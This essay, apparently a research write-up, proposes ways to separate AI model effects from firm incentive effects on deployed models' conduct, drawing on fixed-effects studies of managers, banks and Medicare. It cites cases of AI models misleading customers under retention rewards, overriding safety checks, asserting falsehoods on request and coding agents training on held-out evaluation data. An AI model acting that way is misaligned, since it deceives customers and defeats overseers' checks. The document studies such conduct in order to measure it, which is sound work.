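The experiment also shows that how managers are chosen affects team performance. In half of the sessions, the people who most wanted to be managers got the role, and their teams performed 0.1 standard deviations worse than teams whose managers were chosen by lottery.

Outside the laboratory, some large employers rotate managers among similar offices. Fenizia (2022), in *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector*, studied rotation at the Italian Social Security Agency using quarterly records from 2011 to 2017. She measured productivity as a weighted total of each office's output divided by its full-time-equivalent staff, and estimated that a manager one standard deviation more talented than average raised it by 10%. Most of the gain came from older workers retiring. Each office had one manager at a time, which avoids the problem of shared outcomes. But rotation does not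 assign managers at random, and Weidmann and colleagues caution that studies of this kind often rest on demanding assumptions.

Both studies are good evidence that managers are not interchangeable. But Fenizia's managers all worked for the same agency, and Weidmann and colleagues' managers all did the same task in the same laboratory. Neither study tested whether a manager's habits persist after a move to an employer that rewards different conduct, and the comparison with AI models requires that test.

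### Checks for a study of AI models

A study that applies this design to AI models should first reassign models to random firms many times and check whether the estimated model effects shrink. If firms rarely change models, the study also needs Carow's benchmark to show whether this shuffled test could detect a real effect with so few changes.

A firm might mislead more customers than usual for months because of a confusing price change that has nothing to do with its AI model. In a separate simulation, researchers can generate misconduct rates that are just as persistent but unaffected by the model, then run the whole analysis on them. If they find a model effect at the 5% level much more than 5% of the time, the standard errors are too small.

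Researchers also need direct evidence that a model keeps its disposition from one firm to another. A model that misleads more than its rivals in one group of firms should also do so in a separate group, and the pattern should disappear when researchers shuffle which model is matched to which firm in the data. They should also compare switches that firms chose with switches forced on them, for example when a developer withdraws a model. If conduct changes only when firms choose to switch, the model may not be the cause.

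Firms that run several models should record each one's conduct separately to avoid the attenuation that comes with a shared outcome. With separate records, a firm could also randomly assign each customer to one of two models working under the same targets, which no board can do with its chief executives. That would give a fair comparison of the two models at that firm, and other firms with different targets could repeat the comparison.

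## How would the design work for one AI model used by many firms?

The AI version of the regression needs one row of data for each combination of firm, model, task type and month. One row might record that in March, model X handled 20,000 cancellation requests at the streaming company and misled 120 customers per thousand. The equation is:

y_jmkt = φ_j + μ_m + βI_jkt + δC_jmkt + ε_jmkt

Here y_jmkt is the rate of one kind of conduct when model m works for firm j on task type k in month t. Task types are categories such as cancellations, refunds and billing questions. The firm effect is φ_j, and the model effect is μ_m, which the equation assumes is the same at every firm. I_jkt is the measured part of the incentive system, such as the payment per saved cancellation, and β is the change in the rate associated with a one-unit change in the incentive. If β were 4, an extra dollar per saved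 cancellation would be associated with 4 more misled customers per thousand. C_jmkt covers other measured conditions, such as the language of the conversation, and includes a constant for each task type and each month. The error ε_jmkt is the remainder.

The outcome must be one that a researcher can count the same way at every firm. Misleading statements per thousand contacts would work if "misleading" means that the statement contradicts the firm's own terms. For agents that write software or move money, a researcher could count how many times the agent overrides a safety check per thousand times a check blocks it. A researcher could also measure the share of its errors that the agent fails to report, but this requires an independent record of the errors, such as transactions that staff later reversed.

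Each model's rate also depends on which cases it handles. If model Y hands difficult cancellations to human staff and model X does not, Y will mislead a smaller share of its customers even if the two models behave identically in comparable conversations. The researcher also needs one grader for all firms. If each firm grades its own transcripts, a lenient firm gets a lower firm effect, which doesn't bias the comparison between models. But if the grader is a language model that is more lenient toward models from its own developer, that leniency biases the model effects.

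### Many firms in the same month

An executive's two jobs fall in different years, so comparing them also means comparing two periods of the executive's life and of the economy. But an AI model can work for thousands of firms in the same month. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites research by Kaya and colleagues that found over 10,000 websites using chatbots from outside suppliers, often to deal with customers.

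A firm can also run two models at once, on the same tasks and under the same targets. A researcher can then replace φ_j with a separate constant for each firm in each month, φ_jt, which absorbs anything that affects the whole firm that month. Suppose a regulator warns the streaming company at the end of March, and its managers rewrite the instructions for both models. Model X's rate falls from 12% to 8%, and model Y's from 9% to 5%. The gap between the models is 3 points in both months, and the monthly constants absorb the 4-point fall. If the company had instead switched from X in March to Y in April, its rate would have fallen by 7 points, 4 of them due to the new instructions.

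These constants do not help if the managers rewrite the instructions for Y alone or start sending it the angriest customers. They also prevent the researcher from using a firm that runs only one model to compare that model with others, because the monthly constant absorbs the model's effect along with everything else.

It therefore matters how many firms run several models. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied how businesses buy access to models through the marketplace OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. The share of firms that used more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. But most of these firms did over 90% of their usage on a single model, which suggests that they were trying out the others. The firm-level records come from Azure, which did not sell Anthropic's models at the time, so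 they may miss some of the models that firms used. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites a survey of 100 very large companies in which 81% used three or more families of models in January 2026, up from 68% the previous May.

A small share of a firm's usage can be enough to compare two models. If a firm has 100,000 contacts a month and sends 5% of them to model Y, the standard error of the gap between a rate of 12% and a rate of 9% is about 0.4 percentage points, provided that contacts are independent. A more serious problem is that firms often choose different models for different work. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, added models from Anthropic and Google to its OpenAI models after Gemini did best at drafting in its own tests and OpenAI's o3 did best at pre-trial analysis. If a firm sends all its drafting to one model and all its analysis to another, the researcher can't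 separate differences between the models from differences between the tasks. The researcher then needs a constant for each combination of firm, task type and month, and can use only firms that run both models on the same task.

Even a well-measured gap may apply to only one kind of task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analysed leaderboard scores for AI agents and found that models' strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks accounted for more of the variation than lasting differences between models did. Those scores measure success, and misconduct may not follow the same pattern, but a researcher should still estimate the gap for each task type before pooling the estimates.

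### Separating banks from borrowers

Economists have used firm-by-period constants to study lending. When a company borrows less, either the company wants less credit or its bank is cutting back. Amiti and Weinstein (2018), in *How Much Do Idiosyncratic Bank Shocks Affect Investment?*, separated the two explanations with records of every loan to every listed Japanese company between 1990 and 2010. Many of these companies borrowed from several banks at once. The equation was:

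growth of lending by bank b to firm f in year t = firm effect_ft + bank effect_bt + error_fbt

Suppose a company's loans from one bank shrink by 10% while its loans from another grow by 2%. The company's own need for credit cannot easily explain the 12-point gap, because both banks lent to the same company in the same year. Comparing such gaps across many borrowers shows which banks were cutting back. Amiti and Weinstein estimated that shocks specific to individual banks accounted for 30% to 40% of the fluctuations in total lending and investment. They note that the method would be impossible if each company borrowed from only one bank.

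Banks correspond to AI models, and borrowers correspond to the firms that use them. The bank effects change every year. A study of AI could likewise estimate a new effect for each model every month, in case the developer alters the model without renaming it.

When the design is applied to banks, it measures each bank's effect only relative to a typical bank. The same limit would apply to AI models. If every model became more misleading by the same amount in the same month, the constant estimated for each firm in that month would absorb the increase, and the estimated model effects would not change. The design can therefore rank models but cannot detect a decline they all share.

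Amiti and Weinstein measured loan growth in percentages and weighted each loan by its size in the previous year. This makes the estimates add up exactly to the growth of existing loans at every bank and every firm, which they would not do with logarithms. The same algebra applies to AI models. If the researcher uses plain rates and weights each row by its number of contacts, the predicted number of misled customers matches the actual number for each firm and each model. Plain rates also let the researcher keep the rows in which a model misled nobody, since a rate of zero has no logarithm.

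They prove that adding a term for interactions, which arise when a particular bank suits a particular borrowing firm, leaves the estimated bank and firm effects unchanged. This is true by definition, because they count any part of the match that a bank shares across its borrowers as part of the bank's own effect. The result could therefore make interactions seem less important than they are. For AI, it means that a model effect is a valid average over the firms in the data. If model X misleads more than Y only where firms reward retention, that average will depend on how many such firms the data contain.

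Amiti and Weinstein checked their estimated bank effects against events that should have changed them, including bankruptcies, capital injections and computer failures. A study of AI could do the same with faults that developers disclose. If a developer announces that an update made its model more likely to tell users what they want to hear, the model's monthly effect should rise when the update arrives and fall when the developer withdraws it.

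### Comparing models that never meet

No firm has to run every model. In the invented example below, three firms use four models, and each figure is the number of misleading statements per thousand contacts.

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z | Model W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 10 | 7 | | |
| Firm 2 | | 5 | 6 | |
| Firm 3 | | | | 4 |

At firm 1, X's rate is 3 higher than Y's. At firm 2, Z's rate is 1 higher than Y's. X's rate is therefore 2 higher than Z's, although no firm has run both. With Y's effect set to 0, the model effects are 3 for X and 1 for Z, and the firm effects are 7 for firm 1 and 5 for firm 2, so X's predicted rate at firm 2 is 5 + 3 = 8.

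Model W has the lowest rate in the table, but we can't tell whether it is the most honest model, because W and firm 3, which uses it, are outside the connected set. If firm 3 resembles firm 1, with a firm effect of 7, then W's effect is −3 and it misleads less than any other model. If firm 3's effect is 0, then W's effect is 4 and it misleads more than any other. Firm 3 could bring itself and W into the connected set by running Y alongside W for a month.

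In a laboratory, researchers can fill the whole table. *MedicalHarness* (2026) describes tests of every model in every harness (another word for scaffold), so a model's effect is its average score across harnesses minus the overall average. When the table has gaps, simple averages can mislead. Model Y averages 6 across its two firms and Z scores 6 at its only firm, so they look equal, but Z did worse than Y at the firm that ran both.

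Each link in a chain adds error. If the gaps at firms 1 and 2 each have a standard error of 0.4, the comparison of X with Z has a standard error of nearly 0.6. The chain also assumes that the gap between X and Y at firm 1 would be the same at firm 2. This table can't test that assumption, because firms 1 and 2 supply only four rates and the equation has four constants (two for the firms and two for the models besides Y), so it always fits perfectly. A fifth rate would provide a test. If firm 2 tried X and got a rate of 5 where the constants predict 8, that would be evidence against the additive model.

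With thousands of firms, many would provide such tests, and widely used models would link most of the other firms, but there would be few models to compare. Studies of executives include hundreds of people, each seen at about two firms. A study of AI might have 3,000 firms and eight models. It would measure the differences between those eight very precisely but provide only eight examples from which to learn why models differ. Demirer and colleagues counted far more models on OpenRouter, 651 in December 2025, up from 253 in January, but usage shifted so quickly that none of the ten leading models had existed ten months earlier.

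### Why a firm effect is not an incentive effect

In the chain example, firm 1's effect is 2 points higher than firm 2's. A retention reward is only one possible reason for the difference, as in the two-by-two table.

The study of American patients who moved between regions shows how much else such a constant can contain. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, spent $14,423 on the average enrollee in Miami in 2010 and $7,819 in Minneapolis, after adjustment for age, sex and race. Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams (2016), in *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care*, reasoned that if the gap exists only because doctors in Miami order more treatment, a patient who moves to Minneapolis should immediately receive less. If it exists only because people in Miami are sicker, the patient's use of care should stay the same. They found that patients' use of care changed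 in the year of the move by about half the difference between their old and new regions. In the full model, patients accounted for 47% of the gap between high-use and low-use areas, and places accounted for the rest.

The place effect includes doctors' financial incentives, which correspond to a firm's incentive system. It also includes doctors' beliefs about good treatment, the supply of equipment and skilled staff, competition between hospitals and the influence of neighbours. Finkelstein and colleagues found higher place effects in areas with more for-profit hospitals and in areas where more doctors preferred aggressive treatment. These correlations among places do not show what would happen if a region changed how it paid doctors.

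Place effects were also higher where patients were sicker, which suggests that hospitals build up staff and equipment to suit local patients. Firms probably adapt to their models too. A firm whose model often invents refund rules may add a filter to catch them, and the filter may stay after the firm switches models. The firm effect would then partly reflect the firm's experience with an earlier model.

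For AI, some of what a firm effect captures has little to do with rewards. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared versions of the same named model from different hosts. DeepSeek-R1 answered China-sensitive questions markedly differently when DeepSeek hosted it, and Llama 4 did the same for questions about Meta when people used it through Meta's own chat service. The openly released versions did not show these deviations. The audit could not determine whether the cause was further training or moderation and platform rules, but a regression that treated each pair as one model would attribute the whole difference to the host.

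To learn about incentives, the researcher must measure them and find firms where they vary. If a firm's reward never changes and applies to all its work, its effect can't be separated from the firm effect, just as an executive's effect can't be separated from that of a lifelong employer. Suppose instead that firm 1 stops rewarding saved cancellations in June but keeps rewarding sales of upgrades. Model Y's rate falls from 7 to 4 on cancellations and from 7 to 6 on upgrades. Both tasks share a 1-point fall, which could come from anything that affected the whole firm. The other 2 points of the fall on cancellations may be due to the reward. If the firm had ended both rewards at once, the monthly constants would have absorbed the entire fall.

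Even this comparison fails if managers ended the reward because complaints about cancellations had surged, since the rate might have returned to normal anyway. A firm could avoid this problem by varying its agent's targets across randomly chosen customers. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes similar laboratory tests, which combined different financial incentives with different wordings of a rule.

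### Has anyone run the full design?

No study available by 4 December 2026 appears to have estimated this equation for real firms, with both firm and model effects on conduct. Existing studies supply parts of it.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) follows large companies over time and gives each one a constant, but it measures AI with a score for how far a company has adopted the technology. The score does not distinguish between models, so the study could not estimate a model effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) uses constants for individual developers and months, and includes a placebo test with a false model release, but it covers one company and measures only output and code review. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers deployed four agents that differed only in their underlying model and found large differences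 in how they wrote and what they discussed. The study had one agent per model and one team running them all, so it provides no evidence about firms.

The nearest field study, *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026), examined changes that five AI coding agents proposed to public software projects. About two-fifths of the variation in how long a proposal waited for a decision lay between projects, even after accounting for the agent and the measured features of the proposal and the project. The setting can therefore matter a great deal. But the projects' maintainers or their automated rules often determine the wait, so the result is better evidence of how projects treat agents than of how agents behave. Only 8.3% of the projects had received proposals from two or more of the agents, which is necessary for comparing agents directly within a project. In the main sample, these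 projects also differed much less from one another in waiting times than the rest did, so results from them may not apply to the others.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, came closest to fitting the equation itself, with scaffolds in place of firms. They used the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real programming problems, and fitted one constant for each scaffold and one for each model. The scaffold constants spanned 37.6 percentage points and the model constants 47.9. The additive equation explained 98.9% of the variation, but a close fit was almost guaranteed because there were 16 constants for only 20 combinations of scaffold and model. In direct tests, the gap between two scaffolds depended significantly on the model in six of nine comparisons, contrary to the equation. For one pair, the better scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet was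 the worse one with GPT-4o.

Liu and colleagues do not claim that the constants are causal, since some teams worked harder than others or tuned a scaffold to suit one model. Their records were also poor. Only 61 of the 134 entries had a single usable label for the model, and the same model sometimes appeared under different names. Entries with matching labels were not necessarily the same system. Three entries that listed the same scaffold and model, submitted on different dates, solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 problems.

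## What counts as the same model in two firms?

An executive who changes employers is the same person in both jobs, but two firms that list the same AI model in their records may be running different systems. The weights (the numbers learned in training that determine the model's output), the filters around them and the software that runs them can all differ under one name. The regression estimates one constant per model, so the researcher first has to decide what that constant describes.

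### Five possible units

The narrowest unit is a snapshot, one fixed set of weights. A dated version is a name under which a developer promises to keep supplying the same snapshot. The other units in the table are progressively broader.

| Unit | Example | What its model effect would measure | What could contaminate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | One fixed set of weights | The disposition that training left in those weights, relative to another snapshot | Serving software, reasoning settings, filters |
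| Dated version | gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | The same, if the developer keeps its promise | Unannounced changes, altered copies at other hosts |
| Product name | gpt-4o, Claude Fable 5.1 | The average conduct of whatever the developer supplied under that name | Updates, safeguards, fallback to other models |
| Model family | All Claude models | The average conduct of one developer's models, weighted by use | Firms' different mixes of old, new, large and small versions |
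| Model with its scaffold | A support agent sold as a package | The difference a buyer would see between two complete systems | Tools, prompts and incentives that come with the package |

If a developer supplies the same filter to every client, the filter is part of the product's effect but not of the effect of the weights alone. A change to one firm's copy of a model causes a problem whether the study compares products or weights. Suppose model X misleads 3 more customers per hundred than model Y at any firm, but the supplier has altered firm A's copy of X in a way that adds another 2. The gap is then 5 points at firm A and 3 at firm B, so the average of 4 is wrong for both firms.

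### Names whose contents change

Developers often offer both a moving name, such as gpt-4o, and a dated one, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) warns programmers that the weights, prompts and safety filters behind a moving name can all change while their own code stays the same.

Some model changes have public dates. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) records that Google routed requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 8 October 2026, so a firm's records could list the new model's work under the old name. A researcher who knows the date can relabel those rows. But the paper found that providers' documents do not date changes within a version.

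The best-known early evidence of drift comes from Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found large changes on several tasks, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that these were openly different versions. The study is therefore evidence that successive versions can differ a lot, but not that developers change models secretly.

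A 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues is closer to the problem a researcher would face. They tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same name, which can refer to different versions of the model over time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A regression with one constant for that name would average the two periods and misdescribe the model's behaviour in both.

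Dated or otherwise fixed model names are safer, but the model's behavior may still change. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used such a name for a Claude model of the 4.6 generation and still got different results when it repeated measurements from June. One component of the model's bias had halved, while another had not changed. In June the model had reasoned before answering in 59% of trials, but it later did so in all of them under the closest setting the researchers could recover. They concluded that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior", because users cannot control the software that serves the model.

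The evidence for a changed snapshot at OpenAI is weaker. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran the same experiment on a dated version of GPT-4o eight times in May 2026 and eight in June. A measure of the model's influence on other agents fell from about 1.2 in May to exactly zero in every June run. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, but a fault in the experiment could also produce exact zeros. Chauvin and colleagues monitored the same dated version between June and December 2025 and detected no change.

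### One set of weights, two products

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model "sharing identical model weights". Fable 5.1 is generally available and has extra safeguards against dangerous uses in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these safeguards in Mythos 5.1 for organisations it has vetted. A study that defines a model by its snapshot would therefore count the two as one model, while a study that goes by product name would count them separately.

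The safeguards can also change which model answers, because the system may hand a conversation to another model when a classifier (a program that screens conversations) flags a request to Fable 5.1. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 took over after cybersecurity flags and Claude Opus 5 after flags for biology or AI research. In about 720 simulated investigations with the safeguards on, Anthropic found that these handovers made conduct slightly worse on several measures because the replacement model was less well aligned. The handovers also reduced how much the system could help with a dangerous task, because the replacement was less capable.

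Handovers may be rare on average but common at some firms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that under 5% of sessions with the earlier Fable 5 triggered the safeguards. Suppose Fable 5.1 misleads 4 customers per thousand and its replacement misleads 10. A bookshop where 1% of conversations change models would record a rate of about 4.1 per thousand, while a security company where 20% do would record 5.2. A regression that labelled every conversation "Fable 5.1" would wrongly attribute the extra 1.1, which comes from the replacement model, to the security company or to Fable 5.1.

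Some conversations change models partway through, so the researcher needs a record of which model gave each answer. Deleting those conversations would remove sensitive requests from Fable 5.1's data but leave them in its rivals' data, so the researcher would have to remove the same kinds of request for every model.

For refunds and cancellations, where these safeguards should rarely act, a researcher can reasonably treat Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one model. If some firms run both on the same refund cases, a regression with a separate constant for each can serve as a placebo test, and the two constants should be almost equal. A large gap would suggest that something besides the weights differs, such as the prompts or the way firms assign cases. For security work, the researcher should treat the two as separate models.

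Requests can also reach the wrong system by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

### Copies that hosts and firms alter

When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can host the model. A host may quantise the weights, storing each number less precisely to save money. It may also add a hidden watermark to the text or make a mistake in its settings. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had published, and found that 11 produced detectably different output. One host's copy of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much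 as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did.

A host can also replace the model. In January 2026 Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a newer one with 14 billion. The change appeared in Together's public changelog, and Chauvin and colleagues also detected it from the outside. If firms with strong retention rewards tend to buy from cheap hosts, such differences between copies could be mistaken for effects of the rewards.

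Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on chosen examples, and its effects can spread well beyond those examples. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code and found that its continuations of Wikipedia articles changed enough for their test to detect. They measured changes in text, so the result doesn't show how a firm's fine-tuning affects honesty.

Fine-tuning could turn the streaming company's incentive into a disposition of the model. If the company trained model X on transcripts of its most successful retention calls, X might learn to invent a notice period and might keep doing so after managers ended the retention reward. The company's copy would no longer be the same model that other firms use. To measure the effect of fine-tuning at that company, it could run the original X alongside its copy under the same targets and compare their behavior.

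### The same upgrade in different scaffolds

Two firms that use identical weights may give the model different instructions and tools. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it was more willing to follow system prompts that asked it to assert harmless-seeming falsehoods. That willingness is a disposition of the model, but the prompts are part of a firm's incentive system, so the disposition might be visible only at firms whose prompts ask for such falsehoods.

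Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, measured how much changing the model affects results in different scaffolds. They asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts whether an American flight will leave late. Each agent could run up to 40 experiments, and the researchers then scored its final program on a million unseen flights. The score was the probability that the program would rank a randomly chosen late flight above an on-time one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The starting program scored 0.7148.

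Three agents, called pi, Hermes and OpenCode, each ran 52 times on a model called GLM-5.3 Flash and 52 times on the larger GLM-5.3. The task, budget and agent versions stayed the same. The table leaves out runs that broke the task's data rules or delivered code that would not run. Its last column compares each gain with 0.0104, the typical standard deviation across repeated runs of one agent on the smaller model.

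| Agent | Average on GLM-5.3 Flash | Average on GLM-5.3 | Gain | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi | 0.7361 | 0.7513 | 0.0152 | 1.5 |
| Hermes | 0.7379 | 0.7446 | 0.0067 | 0.6 |
| OpenCode | 0.7400 | 0.7455 | 0.0055 | 0.5 |

The upgrade was worth more than twice as much in pi as in either of the others, and it moved pi from last place to first. The average gain was 0.0091, but with one run of each model, the smaller one would still have come out ahead 28% of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate the number of runs needed per model as:

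runs = 16 × (standard deviation)² ÷ (gap)²

It would take about 21 runs to detect the average gain, and 39 to 113 to detect the observed differences between agents on the same model. A field study that compared a few long tasks per firm could easily mistake luck for a disposition.

The differences between the agents' gains are less certain than the average gain. pi's gain exceeded Hermes's by 2.7 standard errors and OpenCode's by 3.3, but the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data. When they scored the same programs on flights from a later year, the differences were in the same direction but no longer clear. They also could not check which build of each model the host was running.

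The scaffold may affect conduct as well as performance. In a comparison of GLM-5.3 Flash with a DeepSeek model, 10 of 312 runs broke the data rules, for example by training on labelled data reserved for evaluation. Eight of the ten used the Hermes scaffold, while six used one model and four used the other. This doesn't show that Hermes is generally worse, because on GLM-5.3, Hermes and the pi scaffold each had five runs that broke a rule or delivered unusable code. But a researcher who saw one model only in Hermes and the other only in pi could have blamed the model for a difference between the scaffolds.

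### How to detect a changed model

A researcher can rarely inspect the weights behind a commercial model, but can send it the same inputs repeatedly and check whether the outputs have changed more than chance would explain. Some variation is normal, since in the 2023 study the same versions of GPT gave inconsistent answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions.

Gao and colleagues' test compares two samples of answers to the same prompts, one from a trusted copy and one from the service in question. It counts the positions at which two answers have the same character or token (a word or part of a word), then calculates:

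distance = average match within the trusted sample + average match within the service's sample − 2 × average match between the samples

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match in 20 of 50 positions on average, as do two answers from the service, but an answer from the copy matches one from the service in only 14. The distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. If both were the same model, it would be close to zero. To check whether 12 could be chance, the researcher shuffles the answers between the two samples many times and counts how often the distance is at least 12. In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test typically detected quantisation or watermarking 77% of the time. If the model's weights are secret, the researcher can use an earlier sample from the same service as the trusted one.

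Researchers can make the check stricter by giving both copies the same random seed, the number that determines their random choices. *DiFR* (2025) explains that generation then becomes nearly deterministic, which makes it much harder for an altered model to pass as the original.

Log-probability tracking is cheaper. Some services return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest next tokens. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour, asked for one token in reply and compared these values over time:

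change = average over tokens of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|

In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks would cost an estimated $0.14 a year. Over more than four months, it flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one host). That is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, so a year-long study is likely to have breaks in its data. Almost all the changes affected models with published weights, and none occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No host confirmed a change, although Nebius said it made changes regularly. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned log-probabilities.

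Chauvin and colleagues later developed a method that detects changes to a model from its ordinary output alone. They searched for prompts to which the model was almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two tokens. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to upset that balance, so a prompt that used to produce both tokens starts producing only one. By collecting three answers a day to each of the same five prompts, they found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days.

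These methods can date a change but cannot show whether it affected conduct. One of the 37 alerts probably came from a superficial change in how the service converted tokens to text. The researcher should also keep a fixed set of simulated cancellation requests and replay them after every alert. This takes far more data than dating a change. With 2,000 independent conversations before the change and 2,000 after it, a fall in the share of misleading conversations from 12% to 9% would be about three standard errors.

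### Choosing the unit and splitting its history

A workable rule is to use the narrowest unit that the records can verify and that enough firms share:

1. To study what training put into the weights, use a dated version from one host. To help a firm choose between complete products, use the model with its scaffold. Use a family only to summarise estimates already made for its versions.
2. For every row of data, record the exact name, host, safeguards, reasoning setting and scaffold version, and which model gave each answer. Treat fine-tuned and quantised copies as separate models until tests show that they behave alike.
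3. Run cheap probes every day. Start a new model constant at every announced change and every lasting change that the probes detect, and leave out any days when a host was serving both versions.
4. Replay the conduct cases on both versions, or on samples from before and after the change. Merge the two periods only if the confidence interval for the difference lies within a margin chosen in advance, such as one percentage point. At a misleading rate of 12%, that takes at least 8,000 conversations per period. A difference that is merely insignificant does not justify merging, since a small sample could miss a real change.

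Splitting a model's history need not disconnect the data. Suppose model X changes at the end of March, and the researcher labels it X1 before the change and X2 after it. The two never run in the same month, but firms that also use model Y can link them. If X1 misled 3 more customers per hundred than Y in March and X2 misled 5 more in April, X2 is 2 points worse than X1, provided that Y stayed the same. If Y might have changed too, the researcher can compare both with model Z. If the gap between Y and Z stayed constant while X's rate rose relative to both, that would suggest the difference came from X.

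## Which firms adopt which models, and how does that bias the comparison?

Some of the reasons firms choose a particular model also affect how they treat customers. A researcher can therefore mistake the habits of the firms that buy a model for effects of the model itself, even if every model is labelled correctly.

### Three kinds of selection

Suppose models X and Y are equally honest. Of 200 firms, 100 have harsh retention targets, and their agents mislead customers in 12% of contacts under either model. At the other 100, the rate is 4%. If 80 of the harsh firms and 20 of the mild ones use X, and the rest use Y, X's average rate is 10.4% and Y's is 5.6%. Someone comparing only these averages would attribute the 4.8-point difference to the models, although it comes entirely from the targets.

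Firm effects remove this error because they compare each firm with itself. A harsh firm that has used both models has a rate of 12% with each, so the estimated gap between the models is zero. This works no matter how strongly harsh firms prefer X, as long as some firms have used both models or a third model links the two.

Firm fixed effects do not prevent bias if firms switch from model Y to model X just as they tighten their sales targets. Suppose the two models are equally honest, but tightening adds 4 percentage points to a firm's misleading rate. If half the switches coincide with tightening, the average rate rises by 0.5 × 4 = 2 points when firms adopt X, and the estimated model effect is 2 points when the true effect is zero. More data would make this estimate more precise without reducing the bias. This timing violates the assumption of exogenous switching, the counterpart of exogenous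 mobility in wage studies.

Switches from X to Y provide a partial check. If X really misleads in 2 more contacts per hundred than Y, rates should fall by 2 points on average at firms that make this switch. If the rates stay the same, the researcher should suspect that the timing of the switches produced the original estimate. But a fall wouldn't rule out timing, because firms that drop X may be relaxing their targets at the same time.

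A third kind of selection arises when firms choose the model that best suits their aims. In this example the models really do differ, but only at some firms:

| | Sales-driven firms | Cautious firms |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 12% | 4% |
| Model Y | 6% | 4% |
| Difference | 6 points | 0 points |

Sales-driven firms have a reason to try both models and keep X if it also saves more cancellations. Cautious firms buy whichever is cheaper and rarely try the other. If the gap between the models is 6 points at sales-driven firms and zero at cautious ones, and 90 of the 100 firms seen with both models are sales-driven, the estimated gap is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 points. If the two kinds of firm are equally common in the economy, the true average is 3. The estimate is correct for the firms that tried both, but a cautious firm that replaced X with Y would gain nothing.

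Models can differ enough to give firms a motive to choose one that suits their goals. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) gave five models the same 600 German consumer-credit cases, half of them good risks according to the original records. DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5% of the applicants as good risks and GPT-5.4-mini rated 68% as good risks, although both were right only about half the time. A lender that wanted to expand quickly would have a reason to prefer GPT-5.4-mini.

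The lender could instead tell its existing model how to judge applicants, but in Weller and Barkett's experiment, describing how the original lender had weighed the evidence moved the models only slightly towards its policy. The same technique worked much better for some models on human rights cases. Matching is probably more common where instructions have little effect, because a firm that wants different decisions then has to change its model. The experiment did not involve firms choosing models, so whether lenders do this is unknown.

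### Who buys from whom, and why

The most detailed public figures on vendor choice come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment. Its index tracks payments by more than 85,000 American businesses and counts a firm as an adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product (Ramp, 2026). Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that in October 2026, 44.8% of these businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The sample is not typical of American business. When launching the index, Ramp (2025) called it "a fair criticism" that its customers are more likely than others to adopt AI.

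Investors seem to influence which AI supplier a firm chooses. In March 2026, 66% of firms with venture capital paid Anthropic and 59% paid OpenAI, according to Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?*. Anthropic also led in software, finance and professional services, and OpenAI led in every other sector. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, thinks investors spread AI tools through instructions and deals covering all the companies they fund. The same investors may also press those companies to grow, which could lead to harsher retention targets. Firm effects absorb this pressure if it is constant, but not if a new investor brings a new AI supplier and new targets in the same quarter.

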